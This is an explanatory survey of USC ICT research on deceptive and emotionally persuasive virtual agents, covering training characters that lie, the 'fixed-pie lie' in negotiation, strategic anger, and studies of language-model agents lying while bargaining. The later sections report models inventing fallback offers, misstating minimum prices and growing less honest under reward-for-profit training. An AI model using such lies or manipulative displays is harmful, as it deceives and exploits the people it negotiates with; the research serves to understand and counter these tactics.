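# Deception and persuasion by AI agents: the studies of the USC Institute for Creative Technologies

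## The institute and its characters that lie for training

The Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) is a research centre at the University of Southern California (USC) that builds simulations, games and artificial characters, mainly for military training. USC opened it in 1999 on a US Army contract, to bring computer scientists together with people from Hollywood and the games industry, and the Army has remained its main sponsor. The first contract was worth $45 million over five years. Its successor, worth $100 million, was the largest research deal USC had ever made (Los Angeles Times, *Record Research Grant for USC*, 2004). The latest provides $181.3 million over five years and could reach $362.6 million over ten (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2024).

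Much of ICT's work concerns virtual humans, which are computer programs that converse with people and have a human-like body, face or voice. The early ones played teammates, who shared the trainee's goals and told the truth. In *Virtual Humans for non-team interaction training*, Traum, Swartout and colleagues (2005) drew on Kosovo, East Timor and Iraq to argue that peacekeeping depends on negotiating with people outside one's own organization, who may have other aims and no reason to trust the peacekeepers. A soldier who has practised only with helpful characters is poorly prepared for a local official who is hiding something.

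Five researchers recur in this work. David Traum builds systems that hold conversations and designed most of the characters described below. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist, directs ICT's Affective Computing Lab, which studies emotion in people and machines. Gale Lucas, a psychologist, studies how people respond to virtual humans. As Gratch's doctoral student, Johnathan Mell set out plans for negotiating agents in *Toward Social-Emotional Virtual Humans*. Celso de Melo, another of Gratch's former students, studies how the emotions an agent displays change what people do.

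### Some basic concepts

Most theories of conversation start from the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle. Grice held that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which means saying what is true, relevant, clear and as informative as the situation needs. Traum, in *Non-Cooperative and Deceptive Virtual Agents* (2012), points out that this doesn't explain hostile conversations, such as why a suspect with no wish to cooperate answers at all. Traum therefore separates the duty to respond from the choice of response. A question creates a social obligation to say something, and the person asked can meet it with the truth, an evasion or a lie.

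People have many reasons to evade or lie when they negotiate. Researchers usually study negotiation through multi-issue bargaining, in which two sides divide several kinds of item and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues, in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* (2015), use an antique shop with three crates of records, two lamps and a painting, which can be divided in 24 ways. Player A values the painting and the records most, and player B values the lamps most, so their combined payoff is highest if B takes the lamps and A takes the rest. Each side also has a fallback payoff, which it receives if they reach no deal. The alternative that provides this payoff is called a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). If A already has a tentative offer of $150 elsewhere, A should refuse anything worth less.

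The same shop can illustrate three kinds of deception:

- Misrepresentation is stating something false about one's goals, preferences or alternatives. B has no use for the painting, but claims to love it and then "gives it up" in exchange for something B really wants.
- Withholding is keeping back information that the other side would want. B's fallback is a mere $20, and B never mentions it.
- A strategic emotional display is an emotion shown in order to change what the other side does, whether or not any such state lies behind it. B scowls at a fair offer in the hope of a better one.

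ICT's later negotiating agents use all three. Its training characters rely mostly on the first two.

### Four designs for a deceptive character

Traum arranges ICT's deceptive characters by how much they can work out about deception themselves. In the simplest design, the scenario's author writes the false answers. ICT used this design in C3IT, a training system in which trainees questioned several suspects to find the guilty one. The character has no record of which of its lines are true, so the deception is entirely the author's.

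*A Model of Compliance and Emotion for Potentially Adversarial Dialogue Agents* (Roque and Traum, 2007) describes Hassan, a character who lies only some of the time. He is a local government functionary in Iraq. The trainee interviewing him suspects that someone is levying an illegal tax on a new marketplace, and an exceptionally good interview may reveal that Hassan's own employer is behind it. Hassan has three levels of compliance, each with its own set of replies. When compliant, he answers direct questions truthfully. When reticent, he changes the subject or declines to answer. When adversarial, he may be insulting, or he may politely give detailed falsehoods that sound useful, so the trainee cannot tell how compliant he is from his manners.

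Hassan's level of compliance depends on four numbers: how much he respects the trainee, how respected he feels, how strong their social bond is, and how afraid he is. Software classifies everything the trainee says by type, topic and politeness, then adjusts the numbers. A compliment makes Hassan feel more respected, strengthens the bond and lowers his fear, while a threat does the reverse. Hassan becomes compliant if the first three numbers all rise above one threshold, and adversarial if they fall below another. The trainee can also take a shortcut by offering something Hassan is known to want or, once his fear is high enough, by making a threat he is vulnerable to.

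The weakness of this design is that only Hassan's mood determines whether he lies. When he is antagonistic, he lies about any subject he has a lie for, however trivial, whereas a human official would presumably lie about the tax but not about the road to the market.

ICT's third generation of tactical-questioning characters fixed this by attaching a policy to each piece of information. Tactical questioning is the Army's term for conversations in which small units, usually on patrol, seek information of military value. The character's writer lists what the character knows, adds false versions where wanted, and sets when the character will be truthful, evasive or deceptive about each item. Those conditions can include mood, but also whether a topic has already come up or whether the trainee has made a particular offer. In one sample dialogue in Traum (2009), *Spoken Dialogue Models for Virtual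 Humans*, the trainee asks a later version of Hassan who collects the tax. Hassan admits to collecting it himself only after he says that his family's safety is very important to him and the trainee promises protection.

Amani, the best-known character of this type, was a small system by present standards. She had 89 dialogue acts (distinct things she could do by speaking) linked to 98 sentences, and 681 example sentences helped the software recognize what a trainee meant. People without specialist training built her within a few weeks, and students and other authors later made more than a dozen such characters. The Army adopted ICT's tactical-questioning trainer as a program of record, which has its own standing place in the defence budget.

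An author who marks each sensitive item by hand can protect a secret but forget a related fact that gives it away. Traum's fourth design addresses this problem and grew out of separate work on characters that negotiate. The first of these characters, Dr. Perez in the SASO-ST system, runs a clinic that an Army captain (the trainee) wants to move before a planned attack. Perez decides what to believe by tracking trust, which combines shared goals, the credibility of the captain's past claims, and politeness. The software treats an assertion as a public commitment that the speaker may or may not believe, so either side can be insincere. Because the captain must also keep the attack secret, the exercise taught trainees to withhold information as well as to cope when others withhold it. In one failed session, Perez asks whether the captain is going to attack, and the captain says yes. Traum and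 colleagues count this honest answer as a mistake because it endangers the mission and alienates the doctor.

The later system, SASO4, had two virtual humans and two trainees. *Toward Rapid Development of Multi-Party Virtual Human Negotiation Scenarios* (Plüss, DeVault and Traum, 2011) describes its setting, an Old West town where a ranger and a deputy try to recruit the bartender, Utah, as sheriff. Harmony, who owns the saloon, has demands she cannot discuss in front of Utah. The first working build left out this hidden agenda. In the version Traum describes a year later, each character has a shameful secret to keep from the other, and the trainees succeed only if they separate the two. While everyone is together, the characters must seem to negotiate seriously without giving their real reasons.

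The author of such a scenario names just the secret and the person who must not learn it. The program then works out what else would give the secret away, using a plan made of states (facts that may be true or false) and tasks (actions that need certain states beforehand, their preconditions, and bring about others, their effects). An invented example shows how. An innkeeper objects to moving the town market away from her inn. Her secret, to be kept from the mayor, is that smuggled wine lies in the cellar. Traum's four rules apply to her plan as follows:

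1. *The only task that can establish or remove a secret effect is secret.* The wine can have reached the cellar only by a night delivery through a tunnel, so the delivery becomes secret.
2. *The sole precondition of a secret action is secret.* The delivery needs just one thing, an open tunnel, so the state of the tunnel becomes secret.
3. *A task with a secret precondition is secret.* Selling the wine at the market requires having it in the cellar, so the sale becomes secret.
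4. *If only a secret task can bring a state about, that state is secret too.* If nothing but the sale could pay off the innkeeper's debts, then her being free of debt becomes secret as well.

Because of the word "only", rule 4 would not apply if the inn's ordinary takings could also clear the debts, since a solvent innkeeper would have an innocent explanation. The sale also needs the market to stay next door, but that is one of two preconditions, so rule 2 does not mark it and the innkeeper can keep arguing about the market in front of the mayor. She will not use any marked item as a proposal, argument, answer or justification while the mayor is in the conversation, but she may once he leaves.

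Traum calls the rules heuristics and suspects that rule 2 hides too much, since the innkeeper might have a harmless reason to mention the tunnel, such as a flood. To check the rules, Traum's team gave eight people a short description of the SASO4 scenario and its main secret, and asked them to rate whether each of its 76 concepts would reveal the secret. The program had derived 15 secrets. The majority agreed with the program on all but two concepts, which the program had marked as secret and on which the raters split evenly. On this evidence the rules tend to hide too much rather than too little, and they missed nothing that most raters thought revealing. The test was limited, though, to one scenario and eight raters who already knew the secret. It did not establish whether a listener who didn't know the secret could have guessed it from the characters' conversation.

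In all four designs, the deception came from a human author, who wrote the false sentences, set the conditions for using them, or chose the secret from which the program derived the rest. No character learned through trial and error that lying worked. Anyone who wanted to know why Amani had lied could look up the policy in the authoring software.

### Teaching people to spot lies

*Virtual Humans with Secrets* (Lane, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) directly tested whether such characters prepare people for deception. It used two characters built mostly in the tactical-questioning software. Victor was near a bombing, and Amber witnessed a shooting. Each had about 70 replies in a truthful and a deceptive version, and the trainee did not know which version was running.

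The lies differed from the truths in wording. Earlier research had found that the content of a statement helps somewhat in detecting lies, but that popular signs such as averted eyes are mostly useless. People telling the truth tend to give more detail and to admit gaps in memory. The truthful Victor recalls walking down a named road and hearing several cars screech to a stop, while the deceptive Victor thinks that a few cars "just stopped". A tutoring program suggested questions on request, and a pop-up message explained each cue the first time it appeared.

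The researchers randomly assigned 105 psychology undergraduates to three groups of 35. One group interviewed Victor and Amber after a brief slide introduction to the cues. Another spent a similar time, about 40 minutes, watching a narrated slide show about the same cues, with video examples. The control group did an unrelated task on remembering faces. Two days before and two days after these sessions, everyone watched ten videos of real people giving true or false alibis and judged each one. The researchers scored how well each student separated lies from truths, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

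| Group | Gain in accuracy | Gain in confidence | Gain in knowledge of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual humans | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.83 |
| Slide show | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.95 |
| Control | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

*Gains from first to second test, as effect sizes (Cohen's d, roughly the number of standard deviations). The control group's gains were not statistically significant.*

Both kinds of training worked, and their results did not differ significantly. *Training to detect deception* (Michael, 2010), a thesis by one of the co-authors, likewise found the interactive program just as effective as the non-interactive one. This is disappointing for the argument that trainees need a lying character to practise on, since a slide show also worked. The confidence results are a little worrying too, because the students who had met the characters became much surer of their judgements with no sign of a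 larger gain in accuracy.

Lane and colleagues reasonably reply that the test favoured the slide-show group. Students judged a recorded video, which is close to what that group had practised, and nobody tested whether they had become better at conducting an interview, which only the virtual-human group had practised. The characters were also limited in the version tested, where Victor and Amber had the same intonation and expressions whether they lied or not. Traum's later summary, by contrast, describes characters whose nonverbal behaviour can vary and students who learn to discount unreliable cues. Live practice against a liar could plausibly still help, but this experiment did not show that it does.

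### Whom a character may lie to

Traum argues that whether an agent may ethically lie depends on its role. He considers it reasonable to expect truthfulness from agents that provide services or information, and arguably from tutors. For an opponent in a training exercise, complete honesty "would defeat the purpose of the exercise". Lane's system included both roles, with Victor lying in the main window and the tutor telling the truth about him in a pop-up. Sidekick, a recent ICT guide for veterans, clearly has a role that calls for honesty. *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans* (Bathurst, 2026) describes how it answers questions in conversation about healthcare, housing and benefits, using material that specialists at the Department of Veterans Affairs selected.

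The role-players' lies can partly be defended on the grounds that the trainee has consented. People who question Hassan know that he may lie, much as poker players know that others will bluff, and the exercise depends on their not knowing which answers are false. The deception also serves a purpose, since the software logs every utterance and emotional state so that a trainer can review the session with the trainee afterwards.

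But a soldier ordered to attend may understand the exercise without having agreed to it. A better justification is probably that the lies serve the trainee's own interest in learning, do the trainee no harm outside the room, and are revealed at the end. Consent strengthens this justification, but little of it is needed.

It does not cover everything ICT did with the same software. Traum mentions that some of the tactical-questioning characters served as virtual confederates in psychology experiments. A confederate is a person, or here a program, that plays a role, often without the subject's knowledge. Such deception needs its own safeguards, such as ethical review and a full explanation afterwards. The training also affects the civilians whom trainees will later question. Hassan can give in to bribes and threats, although Army policy forbids both in tactical questioning of noncombatants.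 Roque and Traum accept this for the sake of realism because a trainer will review the session, so it is important that the trainer actually does.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who worked on deceptive robots for the US Navy, saw a legitimate use for deception in war, but warned of significant ethical concerns once such research leaks out of the military domain. His warning appeared in the same collection as Traum's article, Nijholt's *Computational Deception and Noncooperation* (2012). Little in ICT's designs would prevent their use outside the military. The secrecy rules would work equally well in an agent that sells cars to customers who have not agreed to take part in an exercise.

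## Lying about preferences while appearing fair

People who haggle over a car often lie about their alternatives, for instance by inventing a better offer from another dealer. The lie can work, but it tends to leave the other side feeling abused and reluctant to deal again. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) looked for a lie without this drawback, one that would let a purely selfish negotiator, human or artificial, take as much as possible from an ordinary person who still thinks the deal was fair.

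### The fruit basket

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing three apples and three oranges. Ben values each piece of fruit at $5. Ann values each apple at $10 and has no use for oranges, so all the fruit together is worth $30 to each of them.

If both are honest, Ann takes two apples and Ben takes the rest, and each gets $20. This deal is efficient, because no change could help one of them without hurting the other, and fair in that their payoffs are equal. But if Ann says she likes all fruit equally, Ben thinks they have the same tastes, so splitting the six pieces of fruit three each looks right to him, and Ann asks for the apples.

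| Deal | Ann's true payoff | Ann's payoff as Ben sees it | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: Ann gets two apples, Ben the rest | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Lie: Ann gets three apples, Ben three oranges | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Reverse of the lie: Ann gets three oranges, Ben three apples | $0 | $15 | $15 |

*In the first row Ben knows Ann's real preferences. In the other two he believes her lie.*

Ben gets half of what he thinks there is to share. The combined payoff rises from $40 to $45, but Ben gets $5 less than he would have with an honest partner.

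Ben believes Ann partly because of fixed-pie bias, the assumption that the other side wants exactly what you want, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Many people start a negotiation with this belief, so Ann only has to confirm it. If she had falsely claimed to love oranges and hate apples, she would have surprised Ben and given him a reason to think about the claim.

### Why copying the other side is the best lie

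In the misrepresentation game, the liar must first learn the other side's preferences without revealing their own. They must then announce the false preferences that bring them the largest true payoff from a deal that still looks fair and efficient.

Take the second part first, and suppose that the liar already knows what the victim wants. There are N issues (kinds of item), with Lᵢ units of issue i. The liar gets xᵢ of those units and the victim yᵢ. Three sets of weights describe how much each issue matters: aᵢ for the liar's true preferences, bᵢ for the victim's, and fᵢ for the false ones that the liar announces. Each set is a ranking, with N points for the most important issue and 1 for the least. The liar picks the false ranking f that maximizes

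Σ aᵢxᵢ (the liar's true payoff),

given that the two sides will settle on the division that maximizes

Σ fᵢxᵢ (the liar's apparent payoff),

subject to Σ fᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ and xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ Lᵢ, with no negative amounts.

The first constraint, the fairness condition, is that the liar must not appear to get more than the victim. The second is that nobody can hand out more than there is.

Finding the best false ranking is a nested optimization problem, which is generally hard to solve. But Gratch and colleagues report a proof by Nguyen, co-author of a companion technical report, that if every issue has the same number of units, the best false ranking is a copy of the victim's. They call this the fixed-pie lie.

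For goods that can be divided finely, the reason is fairly simple. With equal issue sizes, the whole pie is worth the same total, T, under any ranking. Splitting every issue down the middle would give each side T/2, so a deal that looks fair and efficient can never leave the victim with less than T/2, whatever the liar says. Copying the victim's ranking pushes the victim down to exactly that floor. It also makes every full division look efficient, because the two sides seem to want the same things equally badly. The liar can therefore choose, from all the bundles that the victim values at T/2, the one that the liar will miss least. (The fruit example uses dollars instead of ranks, but the argument still holds because both people value the basket at $30.)

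Gratch and colleagues also compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings over five issues. With divisible issues, the lie always helped the liar unless the two sides really had the same ranking, and the victim always got 7.5 points out of 15. With indivisible items, the lie sometimes gained the liar nothing but never hurt the liar. The stakes are largest when the rankings are exactly opposite. Honesty then gives each side 10.5 points, while the lie gives the liar 12.75 and the victim 7.5.

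These results cover a narrow class of negotiations, in which both sides get nothing if they fail to agree and each side's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs on the individual issues. The liar can misstate the order of their preferences but not how strong those preferences are, and cannot invent a fallback payoff.

### Finding out what the other side wants

A lying agent usually has to ask about the other side's preferences. Gratch and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, but only if they get comparable information in return. The agent must therefore make a statement about its own preferences for every question it asks, and the model does not let it retract a statement. If an agent claims to like apples best and then learns that the other side likes them least, it must either accept a lot of apples it does not want or admit to lying.

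The agent asks only for comparisons, such as whether the person prefers apples to bananas. It chooses each question to minimize the most it could lose by guessing the person's ranking wrongly. This loss is called regret, and the method is called minimax regret.

Suppose the agent is dividing one apple, one banana and one pear, and its true ranking is pear, banana, apple. The person says they prefer apples to bananas, which leaves three possible rankings. In the two that put the apple first, the agent can offer the apple and keep the other two fruits. The split looks even because the apple is worth 3 points to the person and the other fruits are worth 3 together, but the agent actually gets 5 of its 6 points. If the person likes pears best, the apple is worth only 2 points to them and the rest 4, so they will refuse. The agent can ask another question to find out, though this requires another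 statement.

A simulation compared three agents in a five-issue negotiation between two sides that ranked the issues in opposite order. One agent told the fixed-pie lie from the start, answering each stated preference with "me too". Another revealed as little as it could, for example by answering a question about A and B with a remark about C and D. The third was honest and as helpful as possible. Each agent asked between one and ten questions, then made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a truthful opponent.

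Both evasive agents beat the honest one when they asked few questions, and the fixed-pie liar did best once it fully knew its opponent's ranking. Between these extremes, the honest agent sometimes did best, perhaps because the liars had already made claims that limited what they could ask for but didn't yet know enough to exploit those claims. One advantage of merely giving little away, compared with telling the fixed-pie lie, was that the agent could still switch to honesty later.

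### Whether people fall for it

To see whether real people would accept such a deal, Gratch and colleagues recruited 75 participants online. Each read a dialogue between themselves and an imaginary opponent about dividing a basket of fruit, and said whether they would take the opponent's offer. The offer was the same for everyone, and only the opponent's statements about its preferences varied. The opponent either told the fixed-pie lie, stated its preferences honestly, or asked questions and revealed nothing.

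| Opponent's statements | Accepted | Fairness of offer | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| No information | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

*Ratings are on a five-point scale. The lie's advantages in acceptance and fairness were statistically significant. The differences in satisfaction fell just short, and trust did not differ.*

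The "honest" opponent in this experiment made clear that there was a better deal for both sides and then kept the extra value for itself, which people resented. An honest negotiator who wanted a fair deal would have offered more. So the experiment shows that lying about preferences hides an unfair offer well, but not that liars do better than people who are honest and fair.

It was also a weak test of behaviour, because participants only imagined a negotiation, read a script and had no money at stake. With about 25 people in each condition, the difference in acceptance between lying and honesty was roughly eight people.

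ICT's announcement of the work attributed part of the effect to acting. *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal* (Good, 2016) describes a computer that grudgingly accepts an even split with the words "I'm not happy, but I want to be fair." The acting may well have helped, but the experiment cannot show this because only the preference statements differed between conditions.

In a later study, *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* (2016), Nazari and Gratch compared the model with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people. They concluded that it captures how dishonest negotiators win while seeming fair, even in unstructured conversation, and that an algorithm could detect such negotiators from signals they give off. This matters because the original solution relied on restrictive assumptions, such as a single final offer, that real conversations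 routinely break.

Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017), in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, had people negotiate against a lying agent on IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), ICT's web platform for negotiations between people and agents. The agent won more points than its opponents, who still found it fair and honest. In a second experiment, the researchers made the agent push for more. It gained a lot in the short term, but its opponents were unhappy with the result. The lie apparently creates limited goodwill, which an agent can use up by being greedy.

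### The reverse offer

When Ann proposes to take the apples and leave Ben the oranges, Ben can defend himself by proposing that they swap. Either bundle is worth $15 to him, and if Ann had told the truth, she wouldn't mind either. In fact the swap would cut her payoff from $30 to $0, so she must accept the loss or explain why she now cares which fruit she gets.

Ben learns from her refusal that she wants apples more than oranges, even if he never accuses her of anything. He can then ask for an apple on top of his oranges, which brings both of them back to the $20 they would each have had if she had been honest.

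The same test works against the fixed-pie lie in general, at least when the goods are divisible. The liar has chosen two bundles that the victim values equally, so the victim loses nothing by proposing a swap. The test is less reliable in a real conversation, where Ann could change the subject or hedge ("I might like apples a bit more"). Ben also has to think of trying it, and he has little reason to because of his fixed-pie bias.

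The lie is also riskier for someone who negotiates repeatedly. A liar using the fixed-pie lie claims to share each victim's preferences, so a company that used it would have to tell different customers different things, and they could compare what they were told. Good reports Gratch's view that a liar who gets caught looks untrustworthy and finds future deals harder to make.

### Is it only puffing?

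Some lawyers would not call Ann's lie improper. Gratch and colleagues write that the American Bar Association's rules forbid lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but do not treat statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts, on the grounds that everyone expects some "puffing". Critics reply that such lies harm the other side and are therefore unethical even when legal.

The critics have the better case here. Puffing is fairly harmless when both sides discount it, as most people do when a seller calls a price rock-bottom. But Ann's lie about liking oranges helps her only if Ben does not expect it, and participants in the experiment trusted the liar as much as they trusted the honest opponent.

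Gratch and colleagues defend the research by arguing that people must understand a malicious technique before they can counter it. They planned to build lying opponents into a negotiation tutor so that students could practise spotting the lie and making counteroffers. The aim is reasonable, and their analysis did produce the reverse offer, but the 2016 experiment tested only whether people fall for the lie, not whether training helps them resist it. The paper also ends by suggesting that negotiators "should adopt a 'fixed-pie lie'", which is odd advice given the aim of countering it.

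### Language models that lie while bargaining

A programmer chose the lie that ICT's agents told. Agents built on language models can produce lies that nobody wrote, so it matters whether someone asked them to lie.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, compared agents that had explicit permission to deceive with agents whose instructions didn't mention deception. In 50 scenarios, agents competed for a client's contract, each knowing its own abilities and costs, while a separate model with access to the truth counted false claims. When each agent submitted a single bid, the six models made at least one false claim in 90–98% of sessions with permission and in 84–94% without it. Permission evidently made little difference to whether they lied at all. The agents were pitching to a client who couldn't check anything, so these rates may be much higher than in ordinary bargaining.

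Studies of bargaining with off-the-shelf models have found less lying, but still a good deal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave four small OpenAI models much the same instructions that people had received in an earlier house-selling experiment. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. The model o4-mini invented a fallback offer 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for humans. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

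Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, set 13 models against one another in cases adapted from business-school courses, and used a language model to judge who lied. The models lied at very different rates, such as about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent that lied more than its opponent tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains, larger by about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lying (one standard deviation). This is a correlation, and some other trait of the models could explain it.

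Two results bear on ICT's idea of winning while seeming nice. GPT-5.2 had one of the two best reputation scores, also judged by a language model, despite a lie rate of about 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro was close behind. Several models also lied far more when price was the only issue than when there were several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23% to 50%, and o4-mini-high's from 6% to 47%. The fixed-pie lie cannot explain the increase, because it requires at least two issues to trade off. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining encourages claims nobody can check, about costs, urgency or quotes from elsewhere. Such claims are more like the car buyer's invented offer than Ann's careful copying.

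In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told ten models to maximize their own gains and found misleading claims in some of the conversations. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share from 27% to 93%. Its opponent objected and got a fairer deal. In another, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but a Gemini model challenged this and found the best trade available. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that an opponent can limit the harm from misleading claims by challenging them.

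The same experiments tested how models use knowledge of the other side's preferences, which a fixed-pie liar tries to obtain. In a two-resource trade where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, the researchers gave both GPT-6 Sol agents each other's exact values instead of just their rankings. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. This knowledge was enough to shift the gains, whether or not either agent lied.

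*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on training for payoff. Its buyer and seller agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and each had a private limit on the price it would accept. The researchers first ran 320 negotiations with each of five untrained models. A judge scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Agents that knew both sides' limits, facing opponents that knew only their own, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which mostly meant misleading statements that were technically true. Even so, they ended up with only 28–42% of the gains. Some lies were blunter. In a negotiation where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

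The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the gains. A model trained as a buyer got much better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training as a seller lowered the score by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price rose so high that buyers lost money.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that deception emerged from the pursuit of profit alone, but part of the drop in rated honesty may reflect harder bargaining rather than more false statements. When they compared conversations before and after training buyer and seller together, the trained model's messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries, but its offers had moved past what the other side could afford.

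## Anger, sympathy and persuasion from artificial negotiators

An agent can mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose a seller who would accept $350 for a bicycle scowls at an offer of $400. The buyer may conclude that $400 is below the seller's limit and offer $450, an extra $50, although the seller made no claim that anyone could check. Unlike ICT's simulated official Hassan, who lied when his mood was bad, this seller misleads the buyer through the displayed mood itself.

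### Emotion as evidence

People who get angry at an offer have probably judged that it is bad for them and that someone is to blame. An observer can infer that judgement from the anger, a process de Melo's group calls reverse appraisal. *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) connects this to the general ability to work out what others believe and want, which is especially important when their goals may conflict with one's own.

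In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) had participants negotiate by computer with a program that made scripted offers. The participants believed the program was a person and received reports of their opponent's emotions. They conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. A second experiment found that they did so because they used the emotion to estimate the opponent's limit.

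*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) reviews experiments in which people also conceded more to an opponent who seemed disappointed or worried, and less to one who seemed guilty. Anger did not influence people who had more power than their opponent, and it worked only when it was directed at the offer rather than the person.

### Anger from a computer

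De Melo's team tested whether anger still works when people know they are negotiating with a machine. They recruited 150 people, nearly all students, through USC's business school. Each played a seller of mobile phones and negotiated the price, the warranty period and the length of a service contract with a computer agent. The best possible deal was worth 760 points, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100.

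The agent made the same sequence of offers to every participant. After the participant's first, third and fifth offers, it expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, either with an animated face or in typed sentences such as "I am starting to get really angry". The researchers measured how far each participant's demands fell between the first offer and the last.

People conceded about three times as much to angry agents as to happy ones, a statistically significant difference. Concessions to the neutral agent fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment did not establish whether anger increased concessions, happiness reduced them, or both. Emotions shown through faces and through text had about the same effect. The researchers left out 24 people who had reached a deal before the sixth round, as earlier studies had done. But the emotions may have influenced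 who settled early, so the remaining groups may not be quite comparable.

The team later worried that virtual humans with names like Ethan had left some participants unsure whether a person was controlling the character. In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013) therefore told some participants that they faced a "computer agent" and others that they faced another participant's avatar. Everyone actually faced the same program, which showed either anger or no emotion. The analysis covered 72 people.

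| Experiment | What participants were told | Happy | Neutral | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Computer | 48 | 100 | 151 |
| 2013 | Computer | not tested | 157 | 167 |
| 2013 | Another person | not tested | 102 | 287 |

*Average points conceded between the first and last offers.*

Anger from a supposed human won an extra 185 points, while anger from a supposed computer won fewer than 10. The researchers tested the two groups separately, but their figures suggest that a direct comparison would also have been significant. The figures also imply that only 12 people faced the angry "human", so the true effect could be much smaller. People conceded a surprising amount to the neutral computer, which may partly explain why anger added so little.

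The researchers ran a companion experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some partners showed cooperative expressions, smiling after mutual cooperation and looking regretful after exploiting the participant. Others showed competitive expressions, doing the reverse. When the partner was described as human, participants cooperated in 73% of rounds with the cooperative expressions and 55% with the competitive ones. When it was described as a computer, the figures were 64% and 54%, and the difference was not significant. But in a sample of 84, the gaps of 18 and 10 points are too similar to show that the label changed the effect of the expressions in this game.

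De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues found in *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (2018) that when a partner's emotion signalled an intention to compete, people cooperated equally little whether they believed the partner was a human or a computer. An emotional display therefore does not always have less effect when people believe it comes from a machine.

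### Nice and nasty agents on IAGO

IAGO, the platform on which Nazari's lying agent negotiated, lets an agent display emotions as well as converse. The person has a few minutes to divide several kinds of item with the agent. Either side can propose how to divide some or all of the items, send messages, and ask about or state preferences, such as liking gold more than spices. Deals remain provisional until both sides formally accept a division of all the items.

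The agent shows an emotion by changing its portrait and sending an emoticon. The person can send emoticons too, but the software does not read the person's face. Designers also control timing, so an agent can smile for a few seconds before making an offer. Mell and Gratch (2017) point out in *Grumpy & Pinocchio* that designers can have the agent show emotions that do not match its simulated mental state, or show none.

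To try out the platform, the researchers built four agents that never lied and that used the same rules for making and judging offers. The nice agents, Pinocchio and Merlin, apologized when rejecting an offer, looked sad at poor offers and smiled at good ones. The nasty agents, Grumpy and Rumple, sent curt or sarcastic messages, showed anger at poor offers and didn't react to good ones. Pinocchio and Grumpy answered direct questions about their preferences, while Merlin and Rumple revealed a preference only if the other negotiator revealed one in return.

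The researchers assigned each of 196 people recruited online to one of the four conditions. Each person had ten minutes to agree with the agent on how to divide five units each of gold, iron, bananas and spices. The agent wanted iron most and spices least, and the person's ranking was the reverse, so trading could make both better off. If they failed to agree, each got only 4 points.

The nasty agents were more likely to beat their human opponents, and their average lead was larger (d = 0.42, a small to moderate effect). Pinocchio was the only agent that trailed people on average. The guarded agents reduced the combined payoff (d = 0.35) because more of their negotiations ran out of time. People also sent the guarded agents more messages, and sent the most to Rumple, which was both guarded and nasty.

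Every agent had introduced itself as an artificial intelligence named Brad, so nastiness apparently helped an agent that had said it was a machine. This seems to conflict with the 2013 result, but a difference between the agents could explain it. The 2013 agent changed only its face, whereas Grumpy and Rumple were also rude, and the later experiment cannot separate the effect of rude words from that of angry faces. The advantage was also modest. Across all 196 negotiations, the agents won 30 and lost 26, and most ended in a tie. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), in *Welcome to the Real World*, later varied the toughness of the agent's offers separately from its tone.

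### Winning and being liked

In 2017, research teams from several countries entered agents in a competition to negotiate with people on the IAGO platform. In *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League*, Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) report testing five entries and a baseline agent, Pinocchio, on about 25 people each. They ranked the agents by points and by likeability, which combined satisfaction with the deal, liking for the opponent and willingness to negotiate with it again.

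Three of the entries used emotion in clearly different ways:

- Cena opened by demanding 90% of the total value and tried to browbeat people with tough statements and negative emotions.
- Elphaba mixed anger, happiness and sadness, depending on how reliable the person's statements seemed.
- Wotan also opened high but conceded faster than Cena, and its tone was neutral or positive.

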